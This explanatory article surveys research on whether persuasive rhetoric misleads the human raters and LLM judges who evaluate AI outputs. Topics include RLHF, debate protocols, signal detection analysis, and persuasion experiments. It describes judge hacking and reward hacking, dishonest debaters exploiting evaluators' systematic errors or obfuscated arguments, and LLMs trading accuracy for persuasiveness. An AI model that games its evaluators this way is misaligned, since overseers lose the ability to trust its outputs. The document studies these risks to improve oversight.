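# Whether persuasive rhetoric misleads the people and programs that evaluate AI outputs, and what time pressure and emotion add

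## What it means for an evaluator to be misled by rhetoric

In artificial intelligence (AI), an evaluator is a person or an AI model that judges whether an AI system's output is right or good. Developers rely on evaluators' verdicts to shape a system's behaviour during training and to test whether it is fit for use. If eloquent wording leads an evaluator to approve a wrong answer, training can reinforce the error and testing can miss it.

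Several kinds of evaluator judge AI outputs. Paid raters, also called annotators, compare outputs in batches under written instructions. Users judge in passing, by giving a thumbs-up or acting on what they read. Developers hire experts, such as doctors or programmers, to judge outputs that lay raters cannot assess. LLM judges do a growing share of the judging. These are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, used as automated evaluators. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says LLM judges have spread because AI systems now produce work far faster than people can check it. The paper lists code review, content moderation and compliance review among their uses.

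### How a verdict becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare several responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A separate reward model is trained on those choices to predict how people would rate a new response. The developer then trains the LLM to produce responses with high predicted ratings. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that a preference can reflect a response's length, its persuasiveness or its agreement with the annotator's own views. The recorded choice doesn't include the annotator's reason, so the reward model is trained the same way whether the annotator chose a response for its flattery or its correctness.

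Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human annotators with an AI model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) uses the most direct form, in which the judge's verdict is itself the reward. An LLM judge reads a maths problem and a proposed solution, without seeing the correct answer, and replies Yes or No to whether the final answer is correct. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with how strongly the judge leans towards Yes. The model in training writes eight solutions to each problem, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely in future and the others less likely. If the judge scores a fluent wrong solution above a clumsy right one, training therefore favours the wrong one.

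Reward hacking means raising the score that training rewards without doing the intended task better. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits the evaluator's systematic errors. The most important of these errors is false acceptance, judging a wrong answer to be right, which many papers call a false positive. If some wrong answers already pass, selecting answers by score is enough to produce judge hacking, even if the model has no plan to deceive.

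### Merits, rhetoric and Aristotle's three means of persuasion

The merits of an output are the features that bear on whether it is correct or good, such as its evidence and the validity of its steps. Rhetoric consists of features of wording or presentation that can win agreement without adding to the merits. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this idea that raters could score. It defines persuasive rhetoric as anything, other than a plain description of the evidence, that pushes a reader towards an answer. Its examples are appeals to authority or emotion, social proof (the suggestion that others already agree), urgency, flattery, threats and fabricated claims. Fabricated claims fit this list less well because a made-up fact also fails on the merits. An evaluator who looks it up will find it false, whereas flattery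 contains nothing to look up.

The classic analysis is far older. Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, written in the fourth century BC, distinguished three means by which a speech persuades:

- **Argument** (in Greek, *logos*): the speech proves something, or seems to prove it.
- **Emotion** (*pathos*): the speech puts its hearers into a certain frame of mind, and people who feel friendly do not judge as they do when they feel hostile.
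- **The speaker's character** (*ethos*): the speech makes the person who gives it seem worthy of belief.

Persuasion through character can work in AI outputs even when the rater doesn't know which system wrote the text, as is often the case. Aristotle held that this kind of persuasion should come from the speech itself, not from the speaker's earlier reputation. According to *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the speaker has to display practical intelligence, virtue and good will. A chatbot can do that in a few lines by using some technical vocabulary, admitting a small limitation and saying something kind to the user.

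Aristotle's account shows that we cannot treat argument as merit and character and emotion as rhetoric. His category of argument includes proofs that are only apparent, because a fallacy persuades as well as a valid step if nobody notices it. Relying on a speaker's character can also be reasonable. He thought that hearers follow a credible speaker most completely when certainty is impossible and opinions differ. The encyclopedia article suggests that such hearers judge the source because they lack other means of deciding, which is sensible if people who sound trustworthy mostly are.

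Emotion is the most disputed of the three. Aristotle compared moving a judge to anger, envy or pity with warping a carpenter's rule before using it, yet in the next chapter he accepted emotion as a proper means of persuasion. Scholars have argued for more than a century over whether the two chapters conflict. One reconciliation in *Aristotle’s Rhetoric* is that he objected to ready-made formulas for stirring up feeling, which took the speaker "outside the subject", a term of Athenian law for irrelevant pleading. On that reading, a speaker may frighten an audience by describing a real danger. Likewise, when a medical answer alarms its reader about a real and serious drug interaction, the facts justify the alarm.

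### Why the line is hard to draw

The phrase "outside the subject" suggests asking whether a feature would still count in the answer's favour if the evaluator could check everything. This test is hard to apply because evaluators usually cannot check everything, and the features that help them check are often the same ones that impress them.

Clarity is the simplest example of rhetoric that can either help or mislead an evaluator. Numbered steps and named sources make a faulty step easier to find, but they also make an unsound answer look careful. Chen and colleagues, reviewing research on people who work with AI advice, say that explanations can help people rely on the advice when they should, but can also inflate confidence without improving decisions. In their own test material, an AI assistant recommends a restaurant and describes the checks it says it made. It may claim that it reviewed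 the evidence on price again and confirmed that the restaurant fits the user's budget. If true, this claim directs the evaluator to the evidence that matters, but if false, it wrongly suggests that the checking has already been done. The evaluator can't tell which from the style, because the wording is the same in both cases.

The same confident wording may be informative in one system and mere rhetoric in its successor. Suppose that a system writes "certainly" on answers that are right nine times in ten, and "possibly" on answers that are right half the time. An evaluator who cannot check the answers should take this difference into account. But if the developer then trains the system on evaluators' approval, and "certainly" wins more of it, the word will spread to answers that do not warrant it and lose its value as a cue, unless the reward also penalizes confident errors.

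Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing only what surrounds it. Cai and colleagues keep the image, question and candidate answer the same and vary the explanation, so a changed verdict must come from the explanation. The change may not be a mistake, though, since a good explanation of a right answer should persuade a doubtful evaluator. Experimenters need to test both right and wrong answers to find out whether explanations help evaluators or mislead them.

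### Three questions that need separate answers

Worries about persuasive AI tend to run several claims together, and the evidence does not answer them all alike.

Comparing an evaluator's verdicts on plain and persuasive wordings of the same answer is enough to show whether rhetoric affects them. If the verdicts differ, the evaluator is responding to something besides the answer's content. That alone doesn't show that the evaluator makes more mistakes overall.

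If persuasive wording helps right and wrong answers equally, honest systems can use it too, and much depends on which systems do. To test whether it helps wrong answers more, an experimenter has to give both sides the same rhetorical devices. Liu and colleagues do this in debates about detective stories, giving a device sometimes to the debater who accuses the true culprit and sometimes to the one who accuses an innocent suspect.

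Aristotle suspected that both hurry and emotion strengthen the effect of rhetoric. He observed that lawmakers deliberate for a long time while courts decide at short notice, and that jurors may feel so much friendship or hatred that they lose sight of the truth. He added that jurors, who are in a position similar to that of paid raters, decide other people's affairs and so tend to give in to the litigants instead of judging between them. But a hurried evaluator may judge worse whatever the wording. To show that hurry makes rhetoric more persuasive, a study must compare plain and persuasive wording with and without time pressure, and find that the wording makes a larger difference under pressure. Emotion needs the same comparison, but it is harder to study because it can come from the output or from the evaluator's earlier mood.

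### Discriminability and decision criterion

The most useful tool for separating these matters is signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for cases where people must decide whether a faint signal is present. When the theory is applied to an evaluator, the starting assumption is that each answer gives a stronger or weaker impression of being correct. Right answers give a stronger impression on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The evaluator sets a threshold and accepts any answer whose impression of correctness is above it.

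Two quantities then describe the evaluator. Discriminability, written *d′*, is how well the evaluator tells right answers from wrong ones: the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, in units of their spread. The decision criterion, written *c*, is the position of the line, and so measures how readily the evaluator accepts any answer, right or wrong. Cai and colleagues calculate both from rejection rates. In terms of acceptance rates, their formulas come to

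*d′* = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

*c* = −½ [*z*(share of right answers accepted) + *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)]

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.7) is about 0.52. A lower *c* means readier acceptance.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, first in plain wording and then in persuasive wording.

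| Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70 | 50 | 60% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Persuasive | 82 | 62 | 60% | 0.61 | −0.61 |

With plain wording, the evaluator gets 120 of 200 verdicts right: 70 correct acceptances and 50 correct rejections. With persuasive wording, it makes 82 correct acceptances and 38 correct rejections, so accuracy is unchanged, but it accepts 12 more wrong answers. Nearly all the change is in the criterion. Discriminability rises slightly because equal changes in percentage points don't correspond to equal distances on the bell curve. If discriminability had stayed at exactly 0.52 while the evaluator accepted 82 right answers, it would have accepted about 65 wrong ones, and accuracy would have fallen to just over 58%.

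Accuracy also stays at 60% only because right and wrong answers are evenly mixed. With the same acceptance rates, rhetoric would lower accuracy from 52% to about 42% if 180 of the 200 answers were wrong, and raise it from 68% to about 78% if 180 were right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a similar point about people who take advice from an AI system. Accepting advice more readily improves their results when the system is more accurate than they are, and can damage them when it is less accurate. An evaluator whom rhetoric has made more willing to accept answers may therefore do better on an easy test but make more mistakes on the hard tasks where the AI system is often wrong.

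Accuracy alone does not show whether an evaluator has started to demand more or less evidence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes studies of people working with AI assistance because they often report accuracy and agreement with the system but not whether the design has caused such a shift. The shift can also be towards rejection. A long account of checks performed gives a wary evaluator more claims to doubt, and Chen and colleagues found that some LLM judges rejected more correct work as such accounts grew. Negative values of *c* indicate a leaning towards rejection in their paper, the reverse of the convention used by Cai and colleagues, so it is safer to describe a shift in words than by its sign.

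Rhetoric can mislead an evaluator by shifting the criterion towards acceptance or by reducing discriminability, and these problems need different remedies. If the criterion has shifted, a stricter threshold may correct it, though the evaluator will also reject more right answers. If discriminability has fallen, a stricter threshold only replaces wrongly accepted answers with wrongly rejected ones, and the evaluator needs better evidence, more time or more knowledge of the subject.

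### Debate and consultancy

One way to supply better evidence is debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers to the same question and an evaluator decides between them. Each system can expose flaws in the other's argument that the evaluator would have missed. The proposal assumes that true claims are easier to defend under attack than false ones.

In consultancy, the comparison protocol, one AI system argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the evaluator may question it before giving a verdict. Nobody argues the other side, so the evaluator has to find any flaws alone. The difference in results between the two protocols measures what an opponent adds.

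## Theory: whether arguing to win favours the truth

The case for debate is that if training rewards two AI systems only for winning arguments against each other, the truth will tend to win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gave this argument its standard form. It addresses tasks so complicated that a person can't tell whether an answer is right even after reading it.

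### The game and the incentive to expose flaws

After both debaters state their answers, they take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human evaluator then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. The developer trains the debaters by self-play, where a model competes against a copy of itself, as the program AlphaZero did to learn Go.

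In a zero-sum game, a debater gains as much by exposing a flaw in the opponent's case as by strengthening its own. If one debater, Alice, gives a false answer, the other, Bob, earns a reward for showing the evaluator where it fails. Bob is a copy of the same model, so he can find most of what Alice can find. Whether this leads to honesty depends on the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, false answers lose to good opponents, and both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues did not prove the claim for human evaluators, and they say that whether it holds in each setting is an empirical question.

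Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The evaluator prefers Bali until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the evaluator's mind. The evaluator never hears about Bali's beaches or the mild Alaskan summer, because each debater picks the most damaging reply available. One line of argument between strong opponents can therefore stand in for the far larger set of arguments they could have made.

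A mathematical example shows how much a short exchange can settle. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part, and they repeat the process. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the evaluator only has to check whether it is prime.

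Irving and colleagues generalize this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. An evaluator limited to quick calculations can check a single system's answers to problems in the class NP, whose solutions come with a short proof. If both debaters play perfectly, debate lets the same evaluator judge answers to problems in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the theorem doesn't account for rhetoric, because its evaluator is an algorithm. A test for prime numbers, for example, gives the same result however eloquently Alice describes the number.

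### What a human evaluator has to do

The argument carries over to people only if the evaluator judges the last and simplest statement correctly and does not decide while either side still has a good reply. The evaluator must also accept that refuting one point defeats a whole argument, whatever other points it contains, because otherwise a short debate could not replace the full tree. Irving and colleagues warn that people may find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the evaluator may still believe the emotional one.

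Irving and colleagues also worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is instead of by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the evaluator already believes, Bob may be unable to change the evaluator's mind. They think debate works once evaluators are good enough, but don't know whether people are. They list time pressure and emotion among the conditions that might matter. The studies they cite disagree about time pressure, and one found, counterintuitively, that strong negative emotions reduced belief bias.

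The debaters must also be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Self-play ensures this balance. Still, training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this worry but have the debaters compete anyway, because rewarding both for seeming honest would let them agree on the same lie.

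### True facts that add up to a wrong verdict

A debater can mislead an evaluator without lying. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simplified game called feature debate, in which the world is a list of facts that both debaters know. On each turn, a debater reveals one fact. The debaters never lie, because the opponent could point out a lie and the evaluator could check it. The evaluator revises its belief correctly after each fact but hears only *N* facts from each side.

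If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, an honest debater can reveal all of them, and the verdict will be correct whatever the opponent does. With even one more fact, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

A small hypothetical case shows how selection misleads. The question is how likely a used car is to be reliable, and the evaluator starts at even odds. Ten facts favour the car, such as clean inspections, and each is twice as likely if the car is reliable as if it is not. Two facts count against it, an oil leak and a warning light, and each is eight times as likely if the car is unreliable. Kovařík and Carey show that when facts are independent pieces of evidence, their weights simply add:

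log-odds after the debate = log-odds before + sum of the weights of the facts revealed

The weight of a fact is the base-2 logarithm of how many times more likely the fact is if the car is reliable than if it is not. Each favourable fact weighs +1 and each unfavourable one −3.

| Facts the evaluator hears | Total weight | Odds that the car is reliable | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 10 − 6 = +4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
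| Two from each side | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| Seven for the car, two against | 7 − 6 = +1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

When each debater has two turns, the evaluator ends at 6%, although the right answer is 94%. Every fact is true and the evaluator weighs each one correctly, but it treats the four facts as a fair sample when each side has picked its strongest. Kovařík and Carey deliberately build this simplification into their evaluator. The format favours a few striking facts over many modest ones, and emotional wording could make this worse by giving a minor fact more weight than it deserves.

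The model leaves out an important remedy, which is that real debaters can summarize. A debater can say "the car passed ten inspections" in one turn, and an opponent who disputes it has to say which inspection the car failed. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are probably critical to debate's success. But summarizing also lets debaters choose their wording again. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct and each report is accurate, debaters can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and what order to put them in.

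Feature debate can go wrong in other ways that have obvious counterparts in real argument:

- **One side has more to prove.** A ship is watertight only if every compartment is. The honest debater must go through them all, while the opponent can spend every turn on something else.
- **The opponent stalls.** A debater raises a problem that sounds serious but has an explanation. The honest side may need several turns to answer an accusation that took one, and the evaluator's patience may run out first.
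- **Each new fact reverses the verdict.** The evaluator is confident after every turn and changes sides after the next, so whoever speaks last wins.

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether swapping the order of the speakers changes how well they do. If it makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Passing this check proves little, however. In the car example, order makes no difference because each side reveals the same facts either way, but the evaluator still reaches the wrong answer.

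### Flaws that the honest debater cannot find

In feature debate, the honest side knows every relevant fact, but a debater in a real dispute may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step in the argument for it is wrong.

Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the proof fails and that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. By naming the *first* mistake, she accepts everything before it, so she can't retreat from one objection to another, and the evaluator eventually has only one small inference to check. This works only if Alice can find the mistake, and Irving and colleagues ask whether a debater could slip in a hidden flaw that the opponent fails to point out.

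Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. They had been running debates between people, mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). An obfuscated argument has so many plausible steps that neither debater can locate the false one. If an argument has a hundred equally plausible steps and exactly one is false, an honest debater who has to challenge one step has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing correctly. Under the 2018 approach, failure to refute an argument counts as reliable evidence for it, so the false conclusion usually wins.

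Letting the honest debater say that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help. A dishonest debater could say the same about any long and correct argument, and the evaluator couldn't tell the two complaints apart. An evaluator immune to charm would do no better, because the problem is how much work it takes to find the flaw.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) had already noted that the 2018 theory let the honest debater carry out an exponential number of steps, which quickly exceeds what any computer can do. In their new protocols, the honest side needs only a manageable (polynomial) number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But these protocols check a computation that follows given instructions, which an open-ended argument doesn't have.

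The same three researchers addressed obfuscation in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability and doesn't have to say which is false. The prover must then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that smaller claim, which the prover breaks up in turn.

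In the hundred-step argument, an estimator might give each step a 98% chance of being true. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion has only about a 13% chance of being true (0.98^100). The estimator has then rejected the conclusion without finding the flaw. To win, the prover has to show that particular estimates are wrong, and adding plausible steps doesn't give it the knowledge to do that.

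The protocol's guarantee depends on stability, which means that very small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. The hundred-step argument fails this condition. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance, but at 99% per step it has only a 37% chance, and few evaluators could tell those two estimates apart. An honest prover therefore needs a more stable argument, and a true claim that can be supported only by a long, fragile chain of steps may still lose.

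### Errors that a debater can steer towards

However a protocol divides a question, someone has to judge the small claims at the end. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes the process as a tree with human judgements at its leaves. It reports that the institute and the AI company Anthropic have identified systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

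A random error does limited harm because asking again, or asking someone else, will usually correct it. If the error is systematic, the evaluator gets the same kind of claim wrong every time, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into several parts, all true except one, and the evaluator wrongly believes the false part. Bob finds that part and challenges it, but the evaluator still sides with Alice, so Bob's skill does not protect against this form of judge hacking within a debate.

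High average accuracy offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose an evaluator judges 99% of small claims correctly, and a dishonest debater can break up the original claim in 200 ways, each with a different false part. If the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that the evaluator misjudges at least one of the 200 false parts. The debater needs only one misjudged part, which training can find by trial and error.

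In the 2018 paper's digit-recognition experiment, debaters revealed pixels of a hidden handwritten digit to an automated evaluator. The honest side usually won, but the lies that succeeded tended to be claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

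Rhetoric gives a debater another way to produce such errors. One might expect it to cancel out, since copies of the same model can be equally eloquent. In the simplest model, the evaluator's leaning towards the honest side is the sum of two differences:

leaning = (merits of the honest case − merits of the false case) + (rhetoric of the honest side − rhetoric of the false side)

If both sides word their arguments equally persuasively, the merits decide. The false answer wins when its advantage in rhetoric is larger than the true answer's advantage in merits. A dishonest debater may well have such an advantage, because it can choose whichever falsehood is easiest to make appealing, while an honest debater has to defend the true answer.

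The honest debater can also expose the trick, but Liu and colleagues observe that exposing a flaw is useful only if the evaluator recognizes it. Irving and colleagues expected skilled debaters to try both to reduce and to amplify the evaluator's belief bias. They thought this would help if reducing the bias is easier, and do harm otherwise. Complexity theory can't settle which is easier.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell asked social scientists to run experiments on people. By 2026 the theoretical worry was more specific. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, according to a summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Voudouris and colleagues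 hold that evaluators must be reliable on the worst claims a debater could present, and propose diverse juries as a possible remedy.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show to argue that a system trained by debate is safe. They restrict their sketch to low-stakes settings, where a small number of errors is acceptable. A systematic error could violate this condition, because a debater that has learned to exploit it can do so repeatedly.

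### What a jury can correct

A majority vote among several evaluators was the first remedy for belief bias on Irving and colleagues' list. The reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each of five independent evaluators is right with probability *p*, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

P(majority right) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

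If five evaluators judge independently and each is right with probability *p* = 0.6, the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the majority is right 68% of the time. If rhetoric lowers each evaluator's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only 41% of the time. With more evaluators, the gap is wider.

| Each evaluator is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
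|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 45% | 41% | 31% |

Voting therefore amplifies the evaluators' existing tendency to be right or wrong. Adding members makes the verdict more accurate when each evaluator is right more than 50% of the time, and less accurate when each is right less often than that. Rhetoric that lowers each evaluator's accuracy by 15 percentage points lowers the accuracy of the jury of five by 27 points and that of the jury of twenty-five by 54.

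These figures assume independent errors. If all members always make the same mistakes, a jury of any size is right exactly as often as one evaluator. Most real juries fall in between. Suppose that on three quarters of questions each evaluator is right 70% of the time, but on the remaining quarter a bias they all share cuts this to 30%. Each is still right 60% of the time overall. A jury of five is right 67% of the time, nearly as often as with independent errors, but a jury of twenty-five is right only 74% of the time instead of 85%, and no jury of this kind, however large, can exceed 75%. A dishonest debater who can steer the dispute will steer it toward the questions where the bias operates, because the jury of twenty-five gets those wrong 98% of the time.

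LLM judges often share errors in this way. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-member juries was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three LLMs gave the same wrong answer in 82 of the 83 cases where another judging model was confident but wrong.

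Diversity helps if different evaluators are misled by different rhetorical devices. Suppose a device lowers an evaluator's accuracy from 70% to 30%. If it works on all five members of a jury, the majority is right only 16% of the time. If it works on only two, the majority is right 58% of the time, compared with 84% without the device. Members with different backgrounds, or LLM judges from different developers, may still all be impressed by confidence or technical vocabulary. A debater can also combine several devices in one speech, and wins if the combination sways any three of the five.

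## Experiments on people: which features of an argument persuade

In theory, a false answer can win a debate if its advantage in rhetoric exceeds the true answer's advantage on the merits. Liu and colleagues tested how much rhetoric helps a debater when people judge the debate. They used short detective stories, which suit the purpose because each has one true culprit but leaves room to argue about the evidence.

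### Four rhetorical devices in a debate

Two LLMs argued over each story. One accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found especially suspicious. Each took three turns, describing the scene, then making its accusation, then answering the other side. The debaters could interpret the evidence as they liked but could not invent any.

Liu and colleagues generated one plain debate for each of four stories, then regenerated one side's accusation and rebuttal to use one of four rhetorical devices. The culprit's accuser used each device in some versions, and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in others. This made 64 altered debates, or 68 including the plain ones. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the suspect they thought guilty, earning a small bonus if they were correct.

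| Device | What the favoured side does | Shift towards that side (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Places earlier information where it will colour what follows | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Reasons badly, for example with a straw man or a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Uses technical or legal-sounding words that add no substance | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
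| Verbosity | Speaks at greater length and gives an extra reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four pooled | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

With all the devices pooled, using one moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. If an evaluator were otherwise equally likely to choose either suspect, a device would raise its side's chance from 50% to about 59%. Moving the device from one debater to the other therefore changes about one verdict in six. The evidence for each device alone is much weaker. Liu and colleagues planned for only 80 people to see each one, and the interval for every device includes zero. The estimates are also too close together to show that any device works better than the others.

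Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first, but only 41% of the time when the innocent suspect's accuser did. However, Liu and colleagues did not vary the order within a story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so part of the gap may exist because the second pair of stories was harder.

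The participants could also barely tell which speaker was right. They sided with the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% of the time when it was wrong. If the first speaker was right in about half the cases, overall accuracy was about 52%, hardly better than guessing. People with so little else to go on may be unusually easy to sway, and the same devices might have less effect when the evidence is clearer, but debate is meant for questions that evaluators find hard.

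After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias in the debate. Only 30% (88 people) correctly identified the side with the device, and 11% identified the device itself. Those 88 people had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the others. Perhaps noticing the device led them to discount the argument. But because the questions came after the verdicts, people who had already rejected a side may instead have been quicker to find fault with its style.

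Participants who explained their verdicts by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity. This difference was larger than the effect of any rhetorical device. It may only mean that careful readers look at physical evidence, but it makes it worth testing whether telling evaluators to check the evidence behind each argument helps.

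The way Liu and colleagues chose the debates limits how widely the 8.6-point figure applies. Six LLMs judged each altered debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept the debate only if at least one LLM moved towards the side with the device and none moved away, and otherwise they generated it again. The figure therefore applies to rhetoric that had already worked on an LLM judge, and ordinary jargon or long-windedness may have less effect. Training a system to win debates would select for rhetoric in a similar way, so the figure may be more accurate for such a system.

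Liu and colleagues also altered one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, which may have made the devices look stronger than they would be in a live debate. The opponent never said "that is a false dilemma" or asked what a piece of jargon meant. Verbosity wasn't purely rhetorical here, because the longer speech contained an additional reason.

Hurry does not explain why the devices worked. Participants had to spend a minimum time on each speech before they could go on, and Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. Testing whether the devices work better on people in a hurry requires experiments that vary the reading time.

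### Style or quantity of information

Jargon and fallacies change how a debater makes a case. Much larger experiments on political opinion suggest that the amount of information in a case affects its persuasiveness more than most stylistic techniques do.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 LLMs talk with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Each LLM received one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to use techniques from persuasion research, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or deep canvassing, in which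 campaigners draw people out about their own experience.

The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simplest instruction. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

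Many of those claims were wrong, and the methods that made the LLMs more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

- **Asking for facts.** One version of the LLM GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to provide information, and 78% of the time under other instructions.
- **Further training by the developer.** A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.
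- **Selecting for persuasion.** The researchers trained a model to predict which of at least twelve draft replies would persuade best, and sent that reply. For two openly available LLMs, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

False claims did not seem to persuade better than true ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one LLM to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to provide facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. In their other analysis, conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive when the total number of claims was the same. The most likely explanation is that an LLM pushed to produce many facts runs short of good ones.

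If quantity is what counts, an LLM should out-persuade even very skilled people, because nobody can type as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in conversations about ten British policy questions. The LLMs moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, and the researchers had paid them to prepare.

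Many of these debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the LLM would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They wrote longer messages and included more facts, but did not become significantly more persuasive, and the LLMs still led by 4.1 points. The researchers also limited an LLM to human speed and length. Without these limits, the LLMs wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. At 55 words and 92 seconds per message, the LLMs' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

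The slower LLMs also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated these LLMs about 12 points lower on both the strength of their arguments and how much participants had learned from them. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell about half as much. The human persuaders relied mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts.

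Because the restriction changed speed and length together, the experiment can't show which mattered. More claims may give people more reasons to agree. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also suggest that long, rapid messages left people less chance to think of objections. If so, an AI output can put its reader under a kind of time pressure, even without a deadline, by supplying claims faster than the reader can examine them.

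A large number of facts can count as merit or rhetoric, depending on what the reader does with them. A true and relevant fact adds to the merits, but participants responded about equally to accurate and inaccurate claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

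Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three explanations for why arguments with more claims persuade more, which their data can't separate. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular reader, or readers may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The number of claims itself works as rhetoric only in the last case. Under all three explanations, though, an evaluator who can't check the claims gives a system that invents its facts as much credit as one that looks them up.

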